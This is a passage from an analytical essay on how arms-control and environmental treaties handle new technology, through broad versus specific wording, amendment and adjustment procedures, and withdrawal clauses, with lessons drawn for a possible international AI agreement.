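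Article VI may be a better template for AI agreements than Article IV. A similar clause would make each government answerable for the AI developers in its territory and leave the details to national licensing, which a legislature can revise without other countries' agreement. A liability rule could give governments a reason to license carefully. This would be harder to enforce for AI, because a rocket launch is easy to see and trace roughly to its origin, while training or copying a model is far less visible.

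In the same article, Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation replied to Harding that a treaty's first rules will be partly wrong or go out of date, so governments also need a rule-making body that can adjust them. The debris problem and the dispute over lunar mining both support his point. However, space has had a standing committee, COPUOS, throughout. It can discuss any of these problems, but it cannot make binding rules, and one objection can stop it from adopting even its own report.

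## Does broad or precise wording cope better with new inventions?

The Soviet missile of the late 1960s fell outside the Outer Space Treaty partly because the treaty bans nuclear weapons "in orbit". A ban on nuclear weapons anywhere in space would have covered that missile, but also the ordinary ballistic missiles that both superpowers meant to keep.

Political scientists have usually favoured precise rules, because a government can evade an unclear rule without obviously breaking it. In *Convergent Flexibility*, the political scientist Justin Key Canfil (2026) accepts that precise rules work well while technology stays the same, but argues that they fail when it changes. Canfil instead proposes wording that is broad but clear.

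### Generality and vagueness

Generality is the breadth of a term. Canfil's example is a rule for a park in 1885, the year before the motor car appeared. A ban on "vehicles" would have covered cars, since almost anyone would agree that a car is a type of vehicle, but a ban on "horse-drawn carriages" would not have.

A term is vague when its limits are unclear. If a rule banned "unsuitable vehicles", a driver and a pedestrian could read it in opposite ways, and neither would be obviously wrong.

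Canfil expects broad and precise wording to affect treaties differently because of the *Lotus* principle, named after a 1927 court case. Under this principle, states may do whatever international law does not forbid. A specific list of bans therefore permits whatever it leaves out, and a government with a new device only has to show that the device isn't on the list. Under a general term, the government has to explain why the device isn't an example of the banned kind, which is harder. Under a vague term, it can choose the reading it prefers.

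The park rule comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who used it to show that general words have doubtful cases. A car is plainly a vehicle, but Hart asked whether bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are too. A drafter who chooses a broad term therefore usually gets some vagueness with it. Canfil treats breadth and vagueness as separate properties but accepts that they often occur together.

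### A test with an imaginary treaty

Between 2020 and 2025, Canfil had 450 law students and lawyers write opinions on a fictional satellite treaty. Most joined through the national security law societies of five American law schools, and they competed for prizes worth about $25,000. The median participant spent more than two hours on the task.

The scenario is set in 2039. Every country has ratified an Orbital Convention that allows each 1,000 "restricted" satellites. One country has already reached its limit when it invents a new satellite. Participants decided whether the satellite counted as restricted, in which case launching it would break the treaty, and rated their confidence. Canfil combined the two answers into a seven-point score, from −3 (confident that the treaty permits the satellite) to +3 (confident that the treaty restricts it).

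Canfil randomly varied the satellite, the treaty text and the client, which gave eight versions of the case. The satellite was either familiar, differing from earlier ones only in detail, or novel, with a path that never repeats and depends on the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon. The treaty defined a restricted satellite in either specific terms, referring to a "planetary barycenter" (the centre of mass of a planet and its companions), or general terms, referring to a "gravitational centerpoint". The client was either a neutral registration office or the government that had invented the satellite and considered it a top national priority.

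Canfil's *Supplementary Material for Convergent Flexibility* gives the results as a regression, a formula that estimates how much each condition moved the average score:

score = 0.56 + 1.63 (specific text) + 0.58 (novel satellite) − 4.81 (both) − 0.26 (interested client)

In words, the average starts at 0.56 for a familiar satellite, a general text and a neutral client. A specific text adds 1.63, and a novel satellite adds 0.58. If the text is specific and the satellite is also novel, the formula adds both of those amounts and then subtracts 4.81. An interested client takes off 0.26. For a neutral client, this gives four averages:

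| | Familiar satellite | Novel satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Specific text | 2.2 | −2.0 |
| General text | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The specific text restrained the familiar satellite better than the general text did, but most participants thought it let the novel one through. The general text leaned towards restriction in both cases. The two large effects are far beyond what chance would produce. (The main article gives them as 1.66 and −4.84, a trivial difference.)

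The client's interest made no statistically significant difference, and the data make an effect of much more than half a point unlikely. It did change participants' arguments, since those advising the neutral office relied on the plain meaning of the text, while those advising the interested government more often warned that a strained reading would damage its credibility. Canfil concludes that broad wording restrains even lawyers whose clients want a loophole.

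The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks from the averages. Under the general text, the scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 2.2 points on a scale from −3 to +3. With averages this close to zero, that much spread means at least one participant in six thought the treaty permitted the satellite, and the real share was probably nearer a third. So general wording shifted opinion towards restriction, but participants still disagreed a lot.

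Vagueness may have caused some of that disagreement. Two of the four clauses in Canfil's "general" text were broad and two were vague. Canfil mixed them deliberately to make the test harder for the theory, but nobody read a text that was only broad or only vague. The experiment therefore can't support the theory's most original claim, that broad wording does better than vague wording.

The participants also differed from the advisers who interpret real treaties. Their median age was 25, and 60% were still students. The 41% whom Canfil counts as practitioners include third-year law students. Canfil found no sign that age, nationality or legal tradition changed the results, though the sample contained few experienced lawyers to compare.

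The scenario also removed several ways a government could escape its obligations. The treaty gave no right to withdraw, no other law applied, and participants couldn't bring in outside facts. They were competing for a prize for persuasive writing, and none risked losing a job by telling a minister no. Canfil acknowledges that a real government can choose its lawyers or ignore them.

### Tear gas in Vietnam

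Canfil also looks for the same pattern in two real disputes over chemical weapons. The first concerns the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The Protocol has fewer than 350 words and includes no list of chemicals or system of inspections.

In March 1965 the press reported that American and South Vietnamese forces had used tear gas in combat. The United States had developed types much stronger than those police had used. One of them, DM, could kill, and it caused nausea to make soldiers take off their gas masks. US officials argued that gas was more humane than bullets, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, walked through a cloud of tear gas to show that its effects soon passed. Allies still complained, and President Lyndon Johnson stopped the army from using it without his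 permission.

The United States had signed the Protocol but never ratified it. By 1969 President Richard Nixon wanted to join because membership would strengthen the US position in talks on a new chemical weapons treaty. An internal review that August concluded that opinion probably favoured reading the Protocol as a ban on tear gas in war, and that only Australia and Portugal would openly support the American view that tear gas was allowed. In 1975 Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, renounced the use of tear gas in war by executive order, and the United States joined the Protocol.

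Canfil thinks the broad wording left American lawyers with no credible argument for an exemption. The pressure was real, but other governments didn't all agree on what the Protocol meant. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that the Protocol covered all chemical agents of warfare. Two months later Britain announced that it considered CS, the main modern tear gas, to be outside the Protocol. The French text bans "similar" gases where the English bans "other" gases, so a French reader could more easily argue that tear gas wasn't similar enough to mustard gas.

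The American concession was narrower than Canfil suggests. Ford's order renounced only the first use of tear gas, as a matter of national policy, and allowed exceptions such as rescuing downed pilots. His administration still maintained that the Protocol didn't cover tear gas. The question also wasn't entirely new in 1965, because Britain and France had told a disarmament commission in 1930 that they thought the Protocol covered tear gas.

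States settled the matter with a specific clause in Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which prohibits parties from using riot control agents "as a method of warfare" (text published by India's National Authority CWC). The Protocol's general wording had put the United States on the defensive for a decade, a real achievement for a 350-word text, but it had not produced a shared interpretation.

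### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Canfil's second case is meant to show precise wording failing. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. None of them included novichoks, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had secretly developed. In March 2018 somebody used a novichok in Salisbury, England, to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Canfil describes the Convention as an exhaustive list of banned substances and argues that other states could not accuse Russia of a violation because novichok was not on it.

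The Convention's text contradicts this. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a toxic chemical as *any* chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on living things. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and keeps types and amounts that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

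Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water. If an air force puts the same gas into a bomb, it becomes a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is on none of the convention's lists.

The lists tell states which chemicals to declare and open to routine inspection. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* warns that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Schedule 1, which has the strictest rules, is for chemicals that have served as weapons or could do so and have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that companies may make in large commercial quantities. Using novichok to poison someone was already illegal when the parties added novichoks to Schedule 1. The change brought them under that schedule's declaration and verification rules, as Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment* explains.

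Nine days after the poisoning, before the lists had changed, Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was very probably implicated in using a chemical weapon (Kelle, 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). It also accused Russia of failing to declare its old development programmes. Russia denied involvement and suggested that Western countries might have made the agent. Kelle's account doesn't mention Russia arguing that novichok was lawful, which would have been an obvious defence if the lists had left a loophole.

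Canfil's article also wrongly says that Skripal and his daughter died in the poisoning. Both survived, as ChemistryViews reports. Dawn Sturgess, a British woman, died in a second incident that June.

Read correctly, the Chemical Weapons Convention supports Canfil's preference for general wording, because Article II covered a family of weapons that the negotiators had not listed. But the Convention can then no longer serve as an example of precise wording failing to ban something, so the two cases no longer show one treaty coping with new weapons and another failing to. Better examples of that failure are the Soviet missile that stopped short of a full orbit and the Treaty of Versailles, which Canfil mentions. Versailles tightly restricted Germany's conventional weapons after the First World War and so encouraged it to invest in rockets.

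### What lists are good for

Canfil's criticism holds in a narrower form, because precise lists did go out of date and this affected what inspectors routinely monitored. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two whole families of nerve agents to Schedule 1. Their definitions covered roughly 300 billion possible molecules, even before counting some variations. Russia proposed additions of its own and wanted these two families narrowed to seven molecules in total. Critics objected that the Western proposal would cover some substances with low toxicity. The parties adopted the Western proposal and most of the Russian additions on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020. They were the first since the Convention entered into force.

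Two months later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but matched none of them. Research summarized by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that one part of the molecule put it outside the listed families. So a definition can include billions of substances and still miss a closely related one that differs in a feature the drafters held fixed.

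Lists are still useful, because inspectors can check whether a factory makes a listed chemical without judging anyone's intentions. But people may think that only the listed chemicals are banned. The Arms Control Association's report on the 2019 decision was headlined *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, which could easily give that impression. Kelle, a former OPCW official, recommended that the parties formally reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion.

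The criterion mattered again in February 2026, when Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands concluded that Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. The lists name only two biological toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, but the five governments still accused Russia of breaching the Convention in their *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), published by the Government of Sweden. Russia has repeatedly denied responsibility for his death, according to the Cyprus Mail's *UK, allies say they're convinced Kremlin critic Navalny was poisoned* (2026).

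If the five governments are right, clear wording has not stopped the poisonings. Russia has faced some diplomatic consequences, though. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, receiving 46 votes, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026).

The Convention also contains vague wording, which allows a comparison within one treaty that Canfil's experiment doesn't. It permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement" without defining the term. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-type drug into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether the exception covered such drugs. In 2021 the parties decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that spraying drugs of this kind is not a lawful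 form of law enforcement. Russia and China voted against. The vague exception produced the kind of open legal disagreement that Canfil's theory predicts, while the definition of a toxic chemical did not, at least over novichok.

An AI agreement could copy the Convention's structure, with a general prohibition in the main text and precise limits that trigger reporting and inspection. One such limit is a threshold on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer who found a way to train a dangerous system with fewer operations would escape routine inspection but not the prohibition.

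It would be hard to find a general term for AI as clear as "toxic chemical". Scientists can test whether a substance harms people, but they have no agreed test for whether a model is "dangerous" or "superintelligent", so a ban in those words could be vague instead of general. A purpose test would also be hard to apply to a model that can help with both medical research and cyberattacks. Some governments may not want wording that lasts. Canfil suggests that states confident of keeping a technological lead may prefer specific rules that go out of date, because their rivals would then have to negotiate new ones.

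### How courts read old words

International judges can keep a treaty's general terms current. In 2009 the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over the San Juan, a Nicaraguan river on their border. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a permanent right to navigate the river for purposes of "commerce". Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word meant trade in goods, so it didn't cover boats carrying tourists.

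The Court disagreed. It held that when states use a generic term in a treaty meant to last a very long time, judges should generally presume that they intended its meaning to evolve. Costa Rica could therefore carry tourists. The Court also refused to read the right narrowly just because it limited Nicaragua's sovereignty. But it ruled that "commerce" did not let Costa Rica send police boats along the river.

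Broad treaty wording has worked for a new technology. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it promised to open its market for distributing sound recordings. It later argued that the promise covered only physical products such as CDs. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the terms were generic enough to cover music sold over the internet.

These rulings support Canfil's claim that broad terms age better than specific ones, but both came from courts with the power to settle the dispute. Weapons treaties usually have no such court. The NPT and the Outer Space Treaty have no clause that sends disputes to a court, and parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree. Without a ruling, governments can defend opposite readings for years, as they did over missile defence under the Anti-Ballistic Missile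 Treaty.

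## How can a treaty's technical limits be changed without renegotiating it?

A court can decide that "commerce" covers tourist boats, but it can't read a limit of 100 tonnes as a limit of 50. To change a number or a list, the parties have to amend the text, and under the default rules a state that does nothing stays bound by the old version. Drafters have devised several procedures to get around this, which differ mainly in whether silence counts as agreement and whether a government that opposed a change is still bound by it.

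### Amendments that need ratification

Ordinarily, an amendment that delegates adopt takes effect only after a set number of states, often two-thirds of the parties, ratify it.

Amending a treaty can be slow when each change needs acceptance from enough governments. The main safety treaty of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which covers matters such as lifeboats, fire protection and radio equipment. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version between 1966 and 1973, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, none gained enough acceptances to take effect.

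The cause was probably inertia rather than opposition. In 1974 governments put all six sets of amendments into a new convention, and enough states joined for it to take effect in 1980, which they would hardly have done if they had objected to the contents. Ratification takes officials' and legislators' time, and ministers face no penalty for delaying a rule on lifeboats. Under a two-thirds rule, the number of acceptances needed also rises as a treaty gains members. The 1974 convention needed 25 states to take effect, but with 150 parties each amendment would need 100 acceptances.

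The IMO's founding treaty still works this way. Members adopted changes to it in November 1993 that took effect in November 2002, according to i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17 and 19 of the IMO Convention, 1993*. Another set, from December 2021, was still not in force in July 2026 (i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81*). Both sets enlarge the organisation's governing council, so politics may explain some of the delay.

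### Tacit acceptance for ship safety

The 1974 version of SOLAS made silence count as agreement to changes in its technical chapters. Under Article VIII, reproduced in i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as Amended*, the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopts an amendment by two-thirds of the parties present and voting. The amendment counts as accepted after a waiting period, normally two years and never less than one, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' size. It takes effect six months after acceptance.

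In May 2014, for example, the committee changed the code on life-saving equipment. Its resolution, published by the UK government (2020), gave parties until 1 July 2015 to object and set the change to take effect on 1 January 2016. The process took about 19 months, within the 18 to 24 months that IMO gives as the usual range. Bélanger and Morin, in *Treaty amendment procedures*, count 58 amendments to the 1974 convention and 115 to its codes and other binding instruments.

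This is some of the best evidence that a procedure can make a difference, because the subject, the organisation and most of the states stayed the same while the rule changed. Governments have also used the procedure for more than technical details. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they used it to add rules on protecting ships and ports from terrorism, which were adopted in December 2002 and came into force in July 2004.

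A state that objects in time does not have to follow the amendment, but few have objected. The i-law list, which runs to 2018, includes only one objection, from Britain in 1993. One reason may be that other parties can refuse to recognise an objector's ship certificates on the matters the amendment covers. Ships carry these certificates to show foreign ports that they meet the convention's standards. France entered a reservation calling this provision contrary to international law.

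The convention also makes changes easier to accept. A party can postpone an amendment for up to a year without this penalty, and changes to a ship's structure normally apply only to new ships, so owners don't have to rebuild existing ones.

Tacit acceptance works well when states are slow to act, but much less well when they oppose a change. It would not have helped much in the dispute over marine protected areas around Antarctica, because China and Russia are deliberately refusing to agree.

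### Opt-outs and the patchwork of chemical bans

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals such as DDT that break down slowly and build up in animals and people. It began with 12 chemicals listed in annexes, and the parties have added about 20 more. It has 186 parties. The United States signed it in 2001 but has never ratified it, according to the United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*.

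After the parties' conference adds a chemical, the UN notifies every party. A year later the change binds every party that has not filed a refusal, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database. Unlike SOLAS, the convention does not let refusals block a change for the other parties, however many refuse, and it has no equivalent to SOLAS's penalty on objectors' ships.

The convention's second opt-out has had a larger effect. When a state joined, it could declare that changes to the annexes would bind it only if it ratified them. Twenty states did so, including China, India, Russia, Canada and Australia, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention*. Estonia has since withdrawn its declaration. Bélanger and Morin found that Australia had accepted none of 20 added chemicals, India eight and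 China 11.

States without such a declaration sometimes opt out too. In February 2025, a week before the deadline, Britain gave notice that it was "currently unable" to accept the listing of three chemicals, including the pesticide methoxychlor, as the Dutch Treaty Database records. Singapore had filed a similar notice in December. The wording suggests that these governments needed more time, not that they opposed the bans, but a state can maintain its refusal indefinitely. For most other parties, the listings took effect on 26 February 2025, according to the Stockholm Convention secretariat.

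Countries' practices probably differ less than their legal obligations. Since July 2025, for example, Australian law has banned PFOS, a chemical once common in firefighting foam, although Australia had not accepted the chemical's listing when Bélanger and Morin wrote. But other parties can't hold Australia to a domestic ban, which it could repeal on its own. Still, China, India and Russia might not have joined a convention that could impose new bans on them, and then none of its listings would have bound them, not even the first 12.

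### Adjustments that bind every party

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no opt-out from changes to its lists, so the addition of novichoks in 2019 bound every party. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 applies the same idea to limits on industry. It protects the ozone layer by cutting the production and consumption of chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and aerosol cans.

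Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol lets the parties make "adjustments" to the limits on chemicals already on its lists. The secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting, and the parties must first try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as majorities of both the developing countries voting and the other parties voting support it. The adjustment binds all parties six months after the UN notifies them, and none can opt out (text in NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019)).

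The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs show how much adjustments can change a treaty's requirements. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their consumption by the end of the century. After adjustments in 1990 and 1992, they had to cut it by 75% from 1994 and end it from 1996, apart from uses the parties agreed were essential. The parties have made adjustments at seven meetings, the latest in 2018, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The adjustments adopted on 7 December 1995 were due to take effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, eight months later (United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996)).

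The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so a majority has never imposed a new limit on an unwilling minority. The right to vote may still matter, because a government that knows it would lose a vote has less to gain from holding out. Bélanger and Morin make this point about consensus in general, since delegates can usually predict the result of a vote.

Adjustments can't add a new kind of chemical to the Protocol; that takes an amendment, which each state has to ratify. This mattered for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry adopted to replace CFCs. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but some of them warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The parties negotiated for seven years before they adopted the Kigali Amendment on HFCs in October 2016, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The amendment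 needed 20 ratifications and took effect in January 2019.

The amendment did not immediately bind the countries that mattered most. China and India ratified it in 2021 and the United States in 2022. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), up from 169 a year earlier, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025). The 22 that have not ratified include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Algeria and Kazakhstan.

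The slower route has worked, though. The secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Adding a chemical that does not harm the ozone layer to the treaty was also a bigger step than tightening limits on CFCs, so the comparison with adjustments isn't entirely fair.

Two features of the Protocol may explain why governments accepted a rule that could bind them against their will. Developing countries get help with the cost from a fund that the parties set up in London in 1990, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. In 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years, including $360 million in new money. The Protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it, which makes leaving expensive. A treaty that copied the voting rule without the fund or the trade restrictions might not keep its members.

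### Pledges that each state sets for itself

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party writes its own climate pledge and must submit a new one every five years. A party can change its target without anyone's approval. The treaty legally requires parties to submit pledges but not to achieve them.

In December 2015 the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter argued in Project Syndicate that flexible, public pledges were the only approach to climate change that could work. She thought the problem and the technology for dealing with it would have changed by the time states agreed on fixed commitments. She also expected countries to try to outdo one another once their pledges were public. Laurens, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, also recommends flexible targets, so that states can raise their ambitions as conditions change.

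Slaughter's prediction has not held up well. Only about a dozen parties submitted their new pledges by the February 2025 deadline, and by Finke's count most still hadn't by September. Legally, this was the easiest kind of change, since no other state had to agree to it. But it isn't clear that binding limits would have done better, because support for Kyoto's binding targets had already faded. The Paris method removes the legal obstacles to changing a limit, but each government still decides whether to change it.

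### A worked example: ten opponents among 100 parties

Suppose a treaty caps each of its 100 parties at 100 tonnes of some chemical a year. Ninety want to lower the cap to 50 tonnes and ten are opposed. The table shows what would happen under each method. The timings come from the real cases and start on the day the parties adopt the change, so they exclude the negotiations beforehand, which took seven years for the Kigali Amendment.

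| Method | Time to take effect | Who has to meet the new cap | What the ten opponents can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment by unanimous consent | Never | Nobody | Block it for everyone |
| Amendment with ratification (Kigali) | About 2 years for the first states, 10 or more for the rest | Each state that ratifies | Nothing is needed; they keep the old cap |
| Annex with opt-out (Stockholm) | About 21 months | Every state that has not refused, except those that must ratify first | File a refusal within a year |
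| Tacit acceptance (SOLAS) | 18 to 24 months | Every state that has not objected | Object, and accept some penalty |
| Adjustment (Montreal) | About 8 months | All 100 | Comply or leave the treaty |
| Self-set pledge (Paris) | Up to 5 years, at the next round | Nobody, though 90 may pledge 50 tonnes | Pledge 100 tonnes again |

The ten opponents might do better than the table suggests. Under the SOLAS rule, they would need 24 more objectors to stop the change for everyone, unless they had enough of the world's shipping tonnage. Ten states could plausibly have enough, since ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands alone make up more than 40% of the total. A treaty on a chemical might use output instead of tonnage, so that ten states making half the world's supply could stop the change. Under the Montreal rule, ten votes could be enough if they all came from one group. If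 only 18 of the 100 parties were developed countries and all ten opponents were among them, the change would lack the majority it needs in that group.

When ten of a treaty's hundred parties opt out of a new cap on a chemical, they affect more than a tenth of the treaty. Bélanger and Morin suggest thinking of a treaty as a set of commitments between pairs of states. A hundred parties form 4,950 pairs, and 945 of these (19%) include at least one of the ten states that kept the old cap. Even that share may understate the damage, because pollution depends on how much of the chemical the ten produce.

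No method combines speed, individual consent and uniform rules. Requiring unanimity protects consent and keeps the rules uniform, but one state can prevent any change. Opt-outs are fairly quick and protect consent, but they lead to different rules for different states. An adjustment is quick and uniform, but a state may have to follow a limit it voted against. Its only consent was to join a treaty with that procedure.

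### Which procedures do states choose?

Bélanger and Morin surveyed 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015, each with at least three parties. Of these, 335 (48.5%) have amendment provisions, and some have more than one procedure, for a total of 491. They sort these procedures into four groups, according to whether a single state can block an amendment and whether it can stay out of one that the others want.

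| Family | How it works | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Every party must consent, and the change then binds them all | About 34% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft veto | Any party can stop adoption, or let the change pass and stay out of it | 20% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft majority | A majority can adopt the change, and the others may stay out | 39% | 2.75 | 38 |
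| Hard majority | A majority can adopt the change, and the others must accept it or leave | 6% | 1.40 | 30 |

The Stockholm and SOLAS procedures fit the soft majority family, and the Montreal adjustments fit the hard majority family. The International Tropical Timber Agreement is a more elaborate hard majority case. It divides votes between timber-producing and timber-consuming countries, and a member loses its membership if it hasn't ratified an amendment within 90 days after enough others have.

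The two veto families account for 54% of the procedures. The share of new treaties with an amendment procedure has grown from about a third before 1970 to nearly 70% in the early 2000s. The mix of families has hardly changed, however, so drafters have not made it easier to overrule a reluctant state.

Treaties with explicit amendment procedures had an average of 1.42 amendments, against 0.10 for those without. Among treaties amended at least once, the averages were 5.58 and 2.33. Together, these averages imply that parties had amended about a quarter of the treaties with a procedure and about 4% of the rest. States had therefore never successfully used most of the procedures, and the high average comes from a minority of treaties that they amended repeatedly.

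The gap between 1.42 and 0.10 also doesn't show how much difference a procedure makes, because drafters presumably include one when they expect to need it, and treaties with one tend to have more parties (a median of 13, against 6). The comparison between families has the same problem. The history of SOLAS is better evidence of a procedure's effect, although it is a single case.

### Why powerful states resist majority rules

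Hard vetoes are most common where the parties' economies differ greatly in size. In the survey, treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely to have a hard veto and less likely to have a hard majority. Treaties without an amendment procedure also have more unequal parties than those with one. Bélanger and Morin think powerful states prefer to keep the bargaining power they have in an ordinary negotiation. There, the United States can offer access to its market or threaten to stay out of a new agreement, but in a vote among 100 parties its vote may count no more than Luxembourg's.

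This reading of the correlation is plausible, but other explanations could fit. Small treaties more often have vetoes, perhaps because it is easier to get eight governments to agree than eighty. China is an exception among the large powers, since its treaties lean towards the soft majority. But it has joined fewer environmental treaties than most of the other states in the comparison, and mainly large ones, where that procedure is common. Its choices may therefore be weak evidence of how it would want to amend an agreement with two or three rivals.

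Powerful states have accepted majority rules when the rules gave them special protection. An amendment to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, can bind a party that never accepted it, but the United States, Britain and Russia can each veto any amendment. SOLAS protects the states with the largest fleets through its tonnage test. Of the 30 hard majority procedures in the survey, 16 could bind a state that neither accepts a change nor leaves. Most of these cover minor matters, and the parties had never amended the few treaties where such a rule covers important ones. The adjustments to the Montreal Protocol are unusual because governments gave up their veto over limits that cost their industries money.

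An AI agreement between a few leading states and some smaller ones would be small and unequal, and Bélanger and Morin found hard vetoes most often in agreements of that kind. If the parties wanted to be able to lower a compute threshold quickly, they would probably have to give the leading states a protection like those in SOLAS or the test ban treaty.

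## What do end dates and withdrawal clauses do to a treaty's life?

Most treaties let their parties leave, on terms that vary widely, and many also have an end date. A country outvoted on an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol can still leave at a year's notice. A member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, whereas nobody could leave the Paris Agreement in its first three years (Huikuri 2023). A state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy projects, must honour it for another 20 years for existing investments.

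### Why states limit their own promises

States often choose treaties with limited terms, even though a promise that is hard to escape is easier to believe. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argues that governments know unpredictable things will happen after they sign, and that some won't sign at all if the bargain might turn against them. A limited term insures them against that risk.

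Suppose a government is considering a cap on some weapon. The cap is worth 10 points a year to it now. In five years there is an even chance that a new technology will make the cap harmful, at a loss of 30 points a year. Otherwise the benefit continues. The table adds up the points over 15 years. It subtracts 20 points for negotiating a renewal and assumes that the government leaves as soon as it can if the cap turns harmful.

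| Terms | If the benefit continues | If the cap turns harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, with no exit | 150 | −250 | −50 |
| Five years, renewable | 130 | 50 | 90 |
| Permanent, with six months' notice to leave | 150 | 35 | 92.5 |
| Permanent, with two years' notice to leave | 150 | −10 | 70 |

The government would refuse the permanent deal with no exit but accept the five-year deal with the same cap. It would value a permanent treaty that it could leave on short notice about as highly as the five-year deal, so a withdrawal clause can provide much the same insurance as an end date.

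How much the parties lose by holding new talks also matters. If the technology made the cap only slightly harmful, at 5 points a year, the permanent deal with no exit would be worth 75. The five-year deal would be worth 90, but only 70 if the parties lost 60 points by holding new talks. Koremenos predicted that states choose limited terms more often when the future is uncertain and they dislike risk, and less often when they would lose a lot by renegotiating. Koremenos tested these predictions on a random sample of agreements, and the results supported them.

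In the sample in Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law*, the typical agreement has a limited term, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones. Cooperation can outlast any single agreement. For example, coffee-trading countries made a limited-term agreement on export quotas in 1962 and changed the quota shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983.

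Drafters don't always calculate a treaty's duration and exit terms carefully. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that states' existing treaties and institutions also influence how long they make new ones. Arms control supports this. The NPT, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START all say, in nearly identical words, that a party may leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Negotiators presumably copied a formula everyone had already accepted.

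Notice periods protect the states that stay. In the example, lengthening the notice from six months to two years makes the treaty worth less to a government that may want to leave, but it gives the other side two years to prepare. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes two reasons to join a treaty with such a clause, which are that a state can leave if it needs to and that its partners can't suddenly abandon it. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, compared the notice periods of 86 agreements. Finke proposes four months for an AI agreement, which is shorter than roughly 70% of those. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so with a much shorter period the other parties could fall behind before they could react.

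### Battleships, 1922–1936

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan could replace its battleships up to a total of 315,000 tons, against 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a caliber above 16 inches (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower total because the Americans would also have to shrink their fleet.

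The drafters capped other warships at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. Navies then competed by building cruisers close to that size. In 1930 the three largest naval powers closed much of this gap with the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London, which capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936.

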